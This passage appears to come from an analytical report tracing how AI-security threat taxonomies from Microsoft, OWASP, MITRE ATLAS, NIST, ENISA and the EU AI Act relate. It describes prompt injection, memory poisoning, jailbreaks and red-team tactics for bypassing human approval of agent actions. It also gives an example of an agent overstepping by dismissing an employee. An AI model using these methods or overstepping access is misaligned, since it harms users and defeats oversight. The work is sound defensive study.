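Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the leaders say security teams work so hard to stop it that few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it. Some injections may also be recorded under their consequences, such as a data leak. Invicti treats the low count as a sign that defences are working, which doesn't follow from the data.

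Even so, OWASP's method uses incident data to give some weight to how often each kind of failure occurs, which ATLAS's evidence labels do not reflect.

#### What the 2019 list did not foresee

Several entries concern the software around the model more than the model itself. Improper Output Handling occurs when an application passes a model's answer to another component without checking it. If the answer contains a script and a browser runs it, the attacker has carried out an ordinary web attack of a kind OWASP had covered long before language models. Output Integrity, in the machine learning list, instead covers tampering with the answer after the model has produced it.

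Excessive Agency means an application gives a model more power than its task requires. The causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without approval. For example, an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox may use an extension that can also send messages. OWASP recommends limiting access in the application's code, because instructions in a prompt cannot reliably restrain a manipulated model.

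The nearest idea in Microsoft's 2019 list is side effects, an unintentional failure that also involves harm done in pursuit of a goal, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The robot does this because its designers gave it an incomplete goal, while OWASP attributes the harm to the system's permissions, which a security engineer can change without retraining the model.

Unbounded Consumption covers attackers who send requests that take little effort to make but a lot of computing power to answer. Newer models that reason at length before answering make this worse, because a single request can use far more computing power, and limiting the number of requests may not limit the cost. In 2019 Microsoft recorded whether each attack compromised availability, but none of its 17 failures was about exhausting a system's resources.

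The term "prompt injection" did not come from the 2019 list, but the attack loosely resembles Microsoft's reprogramming attack, which is on it. Both can make a system do a task its creator never intended. The methods have little in common, since reprogramming needed a specially computed image, while an injection can be a plain sentence. Respan explains why the usual web defence fails against prompt injection. A database can keep commands separate from the values that users type in, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of text.

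Two risks on OWASP's language model list, Misinformation and Excessive Agency, don't require an attacker. For example, a model can report a software flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer can spend hours investigating it. In this respect the list is closer to Microsoft's 2019 scheme, which covered failures with and without an adversary, than to ATLAS or OWASP's machine learning list. But OWASP doesn't separate the two kinds of failure as Microsoft did, and Excessive Agency applies whatever caused the model to misbehave.

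#### The entries that survive

Supply chain attacks and poisoning carried over most clearly. The 2026 supply chain entry covers adapters (small downloadable files that modify a larger model) and services that merge models or convert them to other formats. It also covers published models that don't match their documentation, and recommends signatures and file hashes. Gu and colleagues had raised the same problem with the Caffe Model Zoo in 2017.

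Microsoft's definition limited poisoning to the training phase. OWASP's entry on poisoning now extends it to data that a model retrieves while in use, and to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that removes the model's safety behaviour. The entry also covers backdoors, which routine tests may not find.

Model stealing had its own entry, Model Theft, in 2023. In the next edition OWASP merged it into Unbounded Consumption, reasoning that an attacker clones a model by making many queries. This description is closer to the attack in Microsoft's list than the machine learning draft's version is, even though "theft" is no longer in the headings. OWASP also dropped the 2023 entry Insecure Plugin Design and divided its content between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain.

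None of this shows that OWASP borrowed from Microsoft. "Poisoning" was a standard term before 2019, and "supply chain" was ordinary security vocabulary. OWASP (2026) does not mention Microsoft in its 2 September release promoting the new edition. Wilson, the project's founder, works at the security company Exabeam, and the four new sponsors are F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. The release does not name the hundreds of contributors, so Microsoft employees may have been among them.

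### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The third list is for agents. OWASP published it on 9 December 2025 as the 2026 edition, according to *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a guide by the security vendor CyberSaint. Keren Katz of the security company Tenable, one of the list's leaders, said in OWASP's announcement that companies were often exposed to attacks on agents without realising that they had agents running.

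The entries have the numbers ASI01 to ASI10. They include:

- goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to achieve
- tool misuse
- privilege abuse
- memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what the agent remembers
- rogue agents

The list came out eight months before OWASP first used incident data to rank the LLM risks, so its order presumably reflects expert judgement alone.

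OWASP separates its LLM and agent lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers models that serve as components, answering questions inside a larger application. Once a model can call tools, remember things between sessions and trigger consequences elsewhere, OWASP treats it as an actor and the agent list applies. Many real incidents fall on the boundary, so OWASP advises using both lists. The LLM list's Excessive Agency entry is a borderline case, and its 2026 text refers readers to the agent list.

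"Poisoning" has moved furthest from its 2019 meaning here. An attacker who poisons an agent's memory leaves the model unchanged and alters stored text that the agent will read later. Microsoft's chatbot Tay falls somewhere between the two meanings, since its users changed its behaviour through conversation, but could do so because it was still learning from them.

Microsoft has a limited but documented role in this list. CyberSaint names the company, along with NIST and Cisco, as a member of the review board and reports more than 100 contributors. This is stronger evidence of contact than anything connecting Microsoft to the machine learning list, but it doesn't show what Microsoft's reviewers changed or whether they drew on the company's taxonomy of agent failures.

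### OWASP's links to ATLAS

The machine learning draft has no links to ATLAS. In the 2025 edition of the LLM list, each entry had its own links to outside frameworks, while the 2026 edition maps all ten risks to nine frameworks in a single appendix. Three of the nine are from MITRE (ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, its catalogue of software weaknesses), and two are from NIST (the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion on generative AI).

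NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy is not among the nine, although NIST had numbered the attacks in it the year before. The appendix therefore links OWASP risks to ATLAS techniques, but not directly to NIST's more precise definitions.

The appendix specifies which version of each framework it uses, which is sensible because ATLAS changes often. OWASP's numbers are less stable than ATLAS's identifiers because they are ranks, whereas ATLAS generally keeps an entry's identifier when it changes the name. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a security report that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous.

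A mapping shows that OWASP considered an ATLAS technique relevant to a risk, but not that OWASP learned of the risk from ATLAS. OWASP is unlikely to have drawn the risks in its first LLM list from ATLAS, which had no entries on language models until 25 October 2023, late in the year OWASP published that list. The machine learning draft also uses different names from MITRE's, with "input manipulation" for what ATLAS calls evasion and "theft" for what it calls extraction.

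Two later entries are better candidates. ATLAS had a technique for extracting a model's hidden instructions in October 2023, more than a year before OWASP added System Prompt Leakage, now called Hidden Context Exposure. The idea could have come through ATLAS, but it could also have come directly from people who experimented with chatbots.

The other candidate is the agent list's sixth entry, "Memory & Context Poisoning". A few months earlier, MITRE and Zenity had added AI Agent Context Poisoning to ATLAS, with Memory as one of its two sub-techniques. The timing and wording are consistent with a link. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury also publicly praised OWASP's 2026 LLM list in the September release, but that came nine months after the agent list and does not establish that Zenity or ATLAS supplied the entry. If either did, the credit for the concept would belong to Zenity rather than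 Microsoft, because the ATLAS technique was based on Zenity's own attack matrix.

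## Government guidance, EU law and threat-sharing formats

The clearest copy of Microsoft's 2019 failure list is in MISP, an open-source platform that security teams use to share reports of attacks. MISP has a public directory of vocabularies for labelling these reports. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre, added all 17 failures to the directory on 11 December, about a month after Microsoft published its list (Dulaunoy, 2019, *new taxonomy for Failure Modes in Machine Learning*).

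### What a machine tag does

A machine tag is a label with a fixed structure that software can read. It has a namespace, which identifies the vocabulary, a predicate, which identifies a category in it, and usually a value, which identifies one entry. Dulaunoy and Iklody (2026), in *MISP taxonomy format*, trace the idea to 2007, when people began using such tags to add locations to their pictures. In Dulaunoy's version of Microsoft's list, the tag for model stealing is:

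`failure-mode-in-machine-learning:intentionally-motivated-failures-summary="5-model-stealing"`

If a bank discovers that someone has copied its fraud detector by querying it, the bank can describe the incident in MISP and attach the tag. Another bank can then search for reports with that tag or set its software to raise an alert when one arrives.

Dulaunoy copied Microsoft's categories and wording, and his file links to Microsoft's page. The supply chain entry has the grammatical error that the Threat Matrix's draft primer also took from Microsoft. The membership inference entry repeats the phrase that Microsoft took from Shokri and colleagues.

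The MISP version also has two errors of its own. The entry on physical adversarial examples has the description of reprogramming, and the last two intentional failures are both numbered 10. A later text with either error probably drew on MISP rather than directly on Microsoft.

For each intentional failure, Dulaunoy kept Microsoft's note on whether the attacker exceeds their authorised access. Seven of the eleven attacks do not involve exceeding it. He left out the examples, the academic references and the notes on which security property each attack compromises. But he kept all six unintentional failures, which ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's machine learning list do not include as a group.

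MISP's directory contains a copy of the vocabulary, but that doesn't show that analysts use it. One person could add it in a single change, and the directory now has more than 150 vocabularies. Dulaunoy and Iklody use other vocabularies for their worked examples. But a lack of public examples would be weak evidence that nobody uses it, because MISP also offers the directory to makers of other sharing tools and organisations often keep their threat reports within closed groups.

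### ATLAS as a separate collection in MISP

MISP also includes MITRE's catalogue, but in a different form. Its *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern* lists MITRE as the author and MITRE's data as the source. Each entry has an ATLAS identifier, a tactic, a full description and a link to MITRE's site. Sub-techniques also link to their parent technique.

The two collections suit different reports. ATLAS has two entries for the stolen fraud detector, depending on what the thief wants the copy for, while Microsoft's single tag covers both. Microsoft's vocabulary also has a tag for an image recogniser that fails in fog, which ATLAS lacks because no attacker is involved. Dulaunoy's file predates ATLAS and has no links to it, so someone searching for one set of labels could miss reports that use the other.

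MISP's copy of MITRE's material contains errors. It lists two ways of acquiring equipment for an attack, internet domains and physical countermeasures, under the Discovery tactic, although the technique they belong to is under Resource Development.

### ENISA's reports of 2020 and 2021

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the first public bodies to publish its own threat catalogue, two months after the Threat Matrix came out.

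ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) lists 74 threats in eight categories taken from the agency's general threat taxonomy. The categories include deliberate abuse, unintentional damage, malfunctions, power or service outages, and legal action. Some threats appear in more than one category because the same damage can be deliberate or accidental. For example, an employee might sabotage a training dataset or corrupt it by mistake. Microsoft's 2019 list similarly separates deliberate from accidental failures, but ENISA's division comes from its existing work on ordinary computer systems.

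ENISA does cite Microsoft in the chapter on threats, for something older than the failure list. It names STRIDE as one of the best-known methods of threat modelling and links to Microsoft's documentation for Commerce Server, an old product for running online shops. STRIDE stands for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing (pretending to be someone else)
- tampering with data
- repudiation (denying an action)
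- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining more access than one should have)

ENISA's six traditional security properties match these one for one. Spoofing violates authenticity, for example, and elevation of privilege violates authorisation. ENISA also adds AI-specific properties, such as robustness and explainability, taken from a checklist by the European Commission's expert group on AI.

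This chapter also uses the phrase "failure modes", but ENISA cites a Springer journal article as its source. Engineers had used the phrase for decades before Microsoft did.

The working group's membership provides little evidence of contact with Microsoft's work. None of its 15 members came from Microsoft. One came from Airbus, a partner in the Threat Matrix, and another from DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies. Either member could have known of Microsoft's list, but the threat chapter cites neither the list nor the matrix.

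ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) covers only machine learning, and its sources are easier to trace. ENISA started from its 2020 catalogue, reviewed more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and consulted the same working group. It identified six main threats, which it linked to weaknesses and then to 37 defences.

| Intentional failure (2019) | Closest threat in ENISA's 2021 report | How they compare |
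|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Evasion | Different name, though the definition mentions "small perturbations" |
| Poisoning attack | Poisoning | Same word; wrong labels are a sub-threat |
| Model inversion | Oracle | An example of a broader threat |
| Membership inference | Oracle | An example of a broader threat |
| Model stealing | Oracle | An example, under the name "model extraction" |
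| Reprogramming | None | |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | Evasion | ENISA's example is an image projected on a house that makes a driverless car brake |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | Data disclosure | Partial match |
| Attack on the supply chain | Compromise of ML application components | Same idea, mainly about software |
| Backdoor | Poisoning | A possible aim of poisoning |
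| Exploiting software dependencies | Compromise of ML application components | Partial match |

ENISA took part of its scheme, the term "oracle", from NIST. Tabassi and colleagues had used it in NIST's 2019 draft as the heading for attacks that work by querying a model. ENISA cites that draft in its definition of the threat, and this citation meets the test for borrowing.

MITRE's *Odyssey* (2021), a report on machine learning security from the month before, also groups its example attacks under poisoning, evasion and oracle. MITRE staff had co-written the NIST draft. In 2021 MITRE used that grouping in one publication and the ATT&CK format, which it had adopted with Microsoft, in another.

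ENISA also drew heavily and directly on research. Its references include Shokri and colleagues on membership inference, Fredrikson and colleagues on model inversion, Gu and colleagues on backdoors, and BIML's taxonomy of attacks. They also include STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of Microsoft's method by Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani, who was a member of ENISA's working group. Microsoft's list, the Threat Matrix and ATLAS do not appear in the last 126 of the report's 232 references, which contain most of the security literature.

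Of the threats in these catalogues, ENISA's data disclosure is the closest to Microsoft's malicious provider, which deliberately recovers a customer's data by querying the model. ENISA points out that a company often has to give its data to the firm that trains its model, and that the data may leak as a result, but the provider may only have been careless.

ENISA also covers sponge examples, which Microsoft's list lacks. Attackers design these inputs to make a model take much longer to compute its answer, and can use them to put a service out of action. The idea comes from academic research by Shumailov and colleagues. OWASP's Unbounded Consumption entry covers a similar problem for language models.

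ENISA's report has less on failures that don't involve an attacker. Its "failure or malfunction" threat covers human error and unreliable hosting, but explicitly excludes models that aren't accurate enough for the situations they meet. This leaves out most of Microsoft's unintentional failures, such as distributional shift and common corruption.

### Guidance from the UK, the US and their allies

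In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines for secure AI system development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines advise developers on each stage from design to operation rather than cataloguing attacks. They use "adversarial machine learning" as the general term and give prompt injection and data poisoning as examples, though only poisoning was on Microsoft's 2019 list.

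The agencies name Microsoft as a contributor to the guidelines, along with Amazon, Google, OpenAI, the SEI and others, but the acknowledgement doesn't show which passages Microsoft influenced. For attack terminology, however, the reading list cites ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. Microsoft appears there as a maker of tools for testing models, including Counterfit, the library of attacks that MITRE's Arsenal also used.

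In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which builds on the guidelines. Its 13 principles cover topics such as staff training, threat modelling and the secure disposal of data and models. The government justifies separate rules for AI on the grounds that its risks differ from those of ordinary software. These risks include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content the model reads.

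The code then became the basis for a standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which published it as TS 104 223 in April 2025 and kept the 13 principles. ENISA noted in 2020 that ETSI had set up an industry group on securing AI, and ETSI was an observer in ENISA's own working group. The standard, however, descends directly from the British code and the 2023 guidelines. Any influence of Microsoft's 2019 list on it would have been at least two documents removed.

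In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partners in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. The agencies organised it around three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. Drift can happen without an attacker, so the guidance covers both of Microsoft's categories, intentional and unintentional failures.

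Microsoft's list has a similar entry, distributional shift, but "drift" was already a common term in statistics and engineering. ENISA used "concept drift" in 2020 when describing model maintenance, and gave dirt slowly building up on a sensor as one cause.

The 2025 guidance uses NIST's risk management framework for its stages of development, and its treatment of poisoned web data follows research by Carlini and colleagues. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, which makes "split-view" poisoning possible. If the owner of an address lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the original image or text before the next developer downloads it. ATLAS describes the same method under its entry for acquiring domains, but Microsoft's 2019 entry on poisoning doesn't include it.

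### The attack terms in Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. It is the only text here that makes protection against named attacks on machine learning a legal duty. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against:

- data poisoning, which the Act explains as manipulating the training data
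- model poisoning, which it explains as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training"
- "adversarial examples or model evasion", meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Laws do not include bibliographies, so the EU AI Act itself is unlikely to document any borrowing. The drafts are more useful because they show when each threat was added. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 added model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks, and the final text of 2024 kept all three.

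The proposal's wording has a close precedent in earlier EU guidance. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission set up in June 2018, published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines warned that attackers may target the data ("data poisoning"), the model ("model leakage") or the underlying infrastructure. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) in the 2021 proposal lists data, model and infrastructure in the same order and gives adversarial attacks as its example for the model.

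Microsoft's list came out seven months after the 2019 guidelines, and nothing places the expert group among the outsiders who saw an early version.

The term "model evasion" also had an EU precedent in a checklist for trustworthy AI that the same expert group published in July 2020. The checklist included questions for developers about data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion. The group explained model inversion as inferring the model's parameters, which most researchers call extraction. Microsoft's definition concerns private features, so the group probably didn't take its explanation from Microsoft.

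ENISA is a possible link between these documents and the Act. It cites both the ethics guidelines and the checklist, and DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for the AI proposal, was an observer in ENISA's working group. This shows that the people concerned were in touch, but not who wrote Article 15.

The terms added in 2023 are harder to trace. NIST's March 2023 draft covered evasion and model poisoning three months before Parliament voted, but both terms were already common in research. The Act also uses "model poisoning" for attacks on components that a developer gets from elsewhere, which is closer to Microsoft's supply chain attack than to NIST's meaning of tampering with the model itself. The adopted recital also mentions membership inference, a term that goes back to Shokri and colleagues.

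None of the terms that would point to Microsoft, such as "perturbation attack" or "model stealing", is in the article.

One of Microsoft's ideas could have improved the wording of Article 15, which requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or performance. Microsoft had recorded that seven of its eleven attacks don't require the attacker to exceed their authorised access. For example, a paying customer who sends misleading images to a recognition service is authorised to use that service. A court would probably read "unauthorised" as applying to the manipulation rather than the access, but the phrase doesn't clearly describe such a customer.

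Article 15 also covers failures without an attacker, in a separate paragraph on errors, faults and inconsistencies. That paragraph includes systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs can become their later inputs. Microsoft had used its chatbot Tay to describe the danger of learning from users, but safety engineers and security engineers have long worked on separate problems, which is enough to explain the Act's division.

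### Which route governments used

The table lists the sources for which there is evidence, whether a citation, an acknowledgement or an earlier draft.

| Text | Main source for AI threats | Microsoft's documented role |
|---|---|---|
| MISP taxonomy (2019) | Microsoft's 2019 list | Source of the text |
| ENISA (2020) | ENISA's general threat taxonomy | STRIDE, cited as a method |
| ENISA (2021) | NIST's 2019 draft and academic research | None for the threats |
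| UK and US guidelines (2023) | ATLAS and NIST, in the reading list | Named contributor; testing tools |
| UK code and ETSI standard (2025) | The 2023 guidelines | Indirect, through the guidelines |
| US and allied data guidance (2025) | NIST's framework and academic research | None for the three risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | Probably the EU's expert group | None |

NIST is the most common of the four possible routes, followed by MITRE. Little of the attack vocabulary in these texts comes from OWASP's lists, probably because OWASP ranks risks for developers, while officials needed definitions. Only MISP copied directly from Microsoft, and that was the decision of a specialist at a national response centre, not government policy.

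Governments that cite ATLAS are using something Microsoft helped create. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) calls the 2019 list one of the earliest of its kind in industry and says the 2020 matrix became ATLAS. The history of ATLAS supports the second claim. But that claim doesn't extend to NIST, whose taxonomy began separately and which supplied the only attack heading that an official text demonstrably borrowed.

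## Microsoft's terms for generative AI and agents

Microsoft wrote its 2019 list and helped build the 2020 matrix before chatbots and agents were common products, so it has since needed new terms. By the time it proposed them, others had usually already named the same attacks.

### Prompt injection and XPIA

The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" on his blog in September 2022, shortly after Riley Goodside had shown publicly that typed text could make GPT-3 ignore its developer's instructions. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in content that the model reads. The systems they attacked included Microsoft's Bing Chat.

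Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection XPIA. Its AI Red Team was using the abbreviation for "cross-prompt injection attack" by January 2025, when it published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. Three months later, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, expanded it as "Cross Domain Prompt Injection". The paper also noted that others in the industry commonly say "indirect prompt injection" and that the two terms are interchangeable.

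The words "cross domain" in Microsoft's term usefully point to why the attack works, because text crosses from a place where an attacker can write to a place where the model looks for instructions. "Indirect" conveys only that the attacker isn't the person typing. The X may echo XSS, the usual abbreviation for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in someone else's web page.

MITRE, NIST and OWASP all kept Willison's term in the titles of their entries. Microsoft worked with MITRE on the update that added LLM Prompt Injection to ATLAS, so it either had not yet adopted XPIA or did not insist on it. The British government's code of practice also uses the term "indirect prompt injection".

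A third name, "agent hijacking", appears in the title of a January 2025 NIST blog post that Bryan and colleagues list as related work. It describes the result of an indirect injection, in which the agent works for someone else. None of these names replaced the others inside the organisations that use them, so an analyst who searches Microsoft's reports only for "indirect prompt injection" may miss some that use only "XPIA".

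### Crescendo and Skeleton Key

Microsoft has also named particular jailbreaks. Crescendo comes from an April 2024 paper by Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan, who all worked at Microsoft. Russinovich introduced Skeleton Key on the company's security blog that June, after calling the technique "Master Key" in a conference talk in May.

Crescendo's spread is better documented, since MITRE cites it in the ATLAS entry on jailbreaks. Bryan and colleagues write of "a jailbreak like Crescendo" without explaining or citing it, so they evidently expected readers to know the name. They don't mention Skeleton Key, although Russinovich co-wrote the paper.

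Neither name is the title of an entry in ATLAS, NIST's index or OWASP's lists. ATLAS has a general entry called LLM Jailbreak, and OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This is probably because a catalogue entry has to remain useful after developers train a model to resist a particular method. Analysts use a method's name more as they use the name of a computer virus, to identify one thing, and mostly forget it afterwards.

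Even Microsoft doesn't always use its own names for attacks. In 2026 its AI Red Team reported that "incremental escalation", in which no single step looks alarming, was highly effective against agents. Microsoft's Crescendo attack also proceeds by small steps, but the team's announcement doesn't mention it.

### How Microsoft compiled its list of agent failures

Microsoft published the agent taxonomy in April 2025 and presented it as a continuation of the work that began with the 2019 list. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the first author of the 2019 list, is the last author of the taxonomy, which supports that claim.

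Bryan and colleagues started from the World Economic Forum's definition of agents as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". They then interviewed people building agents outside Microsoft and worked with the company's research, security, responsible AI and product teams. They used failure mode and effects analysis, an old engineering procedure in which a team lists each way a system could fail and what would follow. They tried to make existing agents fail, reviewed code and read research on systems that did not exist yet.

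The sources were therefore broader than those of the 2019 list, which drew mostly on published papers. But some of the entries were forecasts. Microsoft later called the first version "largely forward-looking", and most of the examples are invented scenarios.

Bryan and colleagues classified 27 failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. A security failure damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, while a safety failure harms users or society. A failure is novel if it occurs only in agents, and existing if it also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents. They list six novel and ten existing security failures, and four novel and seven existing safety failures.

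The split between security and safety looks like the 2019 split between intentional and unintentional failures, but it depends on what a failure damages and not on whether an adversary caused it. Two entries about asking a person to approve an agent's actions show how this works:

- "Human-in-the-loop bypass" is a security failure. In the example, an attacker makes the agent send so many requests for approval that the user stops reading them.
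- "Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent" is a safety failure. The agent asks for permission to send an email without naming the recipients or the contents, and the user unknowingly approves sending a sensitive document to people who shouldn't have it.

Other entries don't fit so neatly. The scheme classes "excessive agency" as a security failure, but its example involves no attacker. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee. In this respect the new scheme is closer to SEI's advice to NIST than to Microsoft's 2019 list.

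All six novel security failures arise in systems with more than one agent. They include adding a malicious agent to a group, impersonating a trusted agent, and splitting a jailbreak into parts that combine only when one agent passes its output to the next. A company running a single agent would find nearly all its security problems among the existing failures.

### The memory-poisoning experiment

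Bryan and colleagues tested one of the existing failures, memory poisoning. They built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and let it decide what to store in its memory and when to check it. They sent it an ordinary-looking email with an instruction to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outside address.

The test set had 30 further emails, ten of which needed a reply and concerned internal code. The attack succeeded in four of the ten. In the other six, the assistant had not checked its memory before replying, so it never retrieved the instruction. The researchers then changed the developer's instructions to encourage the assistant to search its memory before answering, and the success rate rose to more than 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

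The rise is the more useful finding. Consulting memory made the attack reliable in this design, but it also improves an assistant's answers, so a developer could easily make the same change.

The numbers are rough, however. They come from one purpose-built assistant, one model and one kind of attack, with ten relevant emails. Bryan and colleagues don't say how many runs the 80% figure is based on. They recommend requiring outside approval before the assistant stores a memory, and checking whether a stored memory is appropriate before acting on it, but they report no test of either defence.

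### The agent taxonomy beside OWASP and ATLAS

Microsoft published its taxonomy on 24 April 2025. MITRE added its agent techniques that autumn, and OWASP published its agent list in December, so both came late enough to have borrowed from Microsoft.

The table compares Microsoft's 16 security failures with the closest entries in the other two catalogues. Some of the matches are loose.

| Microsoft, April 2025 | OWASP agent list, December 2025 | ATLAS |
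|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | | |
| Agent compromise | Agent Goal Hijack; Rogue Agents | Modify AI Agent Configuration, in part |
| Agent injection | Rogue Agents, in part | None |
| Agent impersonation | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None |
| Agent provisioning poisoning | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, loosely | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Agent flow manipulation | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, in part | None |
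| Multi-agent jailbreaks | None | LLM Jailbreak, without the multi-agent element |
| **Existing** | | |
| Memory poisoning | Memory & Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning, with Memory as a sub-technique |
| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Memory & Context Poisoning | RAG Poisoning |
| XPIA | Agent Goal Hijack, as a common cause | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect form |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None |
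| Tool compromise | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; Tool Misuse and Exploitation | AI Agent Tool Invocation, in part |
| Incorrect permissions | Identity and Privilege Abuse | None |
| Resource exhaustion | None; the language model list has Unbounded Consumption | Denial of AI Service |
| Insufficient isolation | Unexpected Code Execution | An entry from January 2026 on escaping an isolated environment |
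| Excessive agency | None; it is in the language model list | None |
| Loss of data provenance | None | None |

On this generous count, 12 of the 16 have some counterpart in OWASP's agent list and nine in ATLAS. The gaps in ATLAS are partly because each entry has to be something an attacker does. "Incorrect permissions" is a weakness that an attacker finds, so ATLAS can include only what the attacker does with it.

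Almost none of the 11 safety failures have counterparts. None of the agent techniques that MITRE adapted from Zenity covers them, and OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation is close only to the one on consent. The others include a user becoming romantically attached to an agent, an organisation losing the ability to do its own accounts, and an agent deleting a database's existing entries to make room for new ones.

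The frameworks share ideas more often than names. Memory poisoning is the only close match between the titles of Microsoft's security failures and those in OWASP's agent list, and Microsoft's paper cites two earlier sources for it as related work. One is the academic paper *AgentPoison*, whose subtitle mentions poisoning "memory or knowledge bases", the subjects of two adjacent entries in Microsoft's taxonomy. The other is OWASP's guide *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, whose first threat is memory poisoning. OWASP was therefore using the phrase before Microsoft's taxonomy existed and before it published its own Top 10.

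The citations show that Microsoft borrowed from OWASP. Bryan and colleagues define "organizational knowledge loss" as a kind of overreliance and link to the overreliance entry in OWASP's 2023 list. "Excessive agency" was also on that list, and since the Red Team was reading it, it probably took the phrase from there, though it changed the meaning. OWASP counts too many permissions as a cause of excessive agency, but Microsoft gives permissions a separate entry.

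There is little evidence that Microsoft influenced OWASP's agent list or the agent techniques in ATLAS. Microsoft had a seat on the review board for the OWASP list, but nothing comparable links its taxonomy to the ATLAS techniques.

### The revision of June 2026

Microsoft's Red Team issued a second version of its taxonomy after a year of testing working agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes and gave four reasons for the revision.

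One reason was OpenClaw, the agent that MITRE had investigated that winter. Microsoft reports that users created more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours of its release, an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and its add-on marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. Another was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Public databases recorded 99 vulnerabilities in MCP software in 2025. The others were the arrival of agents that operate a computer through its screen and the results of the Red Team's tests.

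| Added in June 2026 | What happens | Earlier counterpart in OWASP or ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Supply Chain Compromise | A tool or template from a third party contains written instructions that change what the agent does | OWASP: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Goal Hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final aim | OWASP: Agent Goal Hijack |
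| Inter-Agent Trust Escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge believes it | OWASP: Identity and Privilege Abuse; Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| Computer Use Agent Visual Attack | An image or screen that looks harmless to a person contains instructions for the agent | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection, in general terms |
| Session Context Contamination | Something introduced early in a session biases the agent's later steps | ATLAS: AI Agent Context Poisoning, with Thread as a sub-technique |
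| MCP / Plugin Abuse | An attacker exploits the way agents connect to tools, for instance by altering a tool's description | OWASP: Tool Misuse and Exploitation, in part |
| Capability / Architecture Disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, hidden instructions or rules for seeking approval | ATLAS: Discover AI Agent Configuration; Extract LLM System Prompt |

Others had already published at least a partial counterpart to each of the seven. OWASP had used nearly the same names for goal hijacking and the agentic supply chain six months earlier, and Microsoft was on its review board. The announcement cites neither OWASP nor ATLAS for any of the seven. Microsoft may have chosen the names independently, since "hijacking" and "supply chain" are ordinary security terms, but if one borrowed from the other, the dates suggest that Microsoft borrowed from OWASP.

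OpenClaw and MCP also make the comparison harder. MITRE and Microsoft were both studying attacks on OpenClaw, and two organizations can write similar entries because they studied the same incident, just as they can when they draw on the same research paper.

Microsoft calls the agentic supply chain failure novel because an attacker can change an agent's behaviour with a sentence, without changing the code. This differs from the 2019 entry, in which the attacker tampers with a downloaded model. Scanning a plug-in for malicious code would not catch a malicious description of what the plug-in does. The Red Team therefore advises companies to treat tool descriptions as code, record which version they use and watch for changes.

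#### What a year of testing found

The Red Team exploited human-in-the-loop bypass more consistently than any other failure. Testers wore users down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too small to need review. In some tests, an attack that began with outside content ended with stolen data or access to other machines, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way in, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning so that one successful injection affected later sessions.

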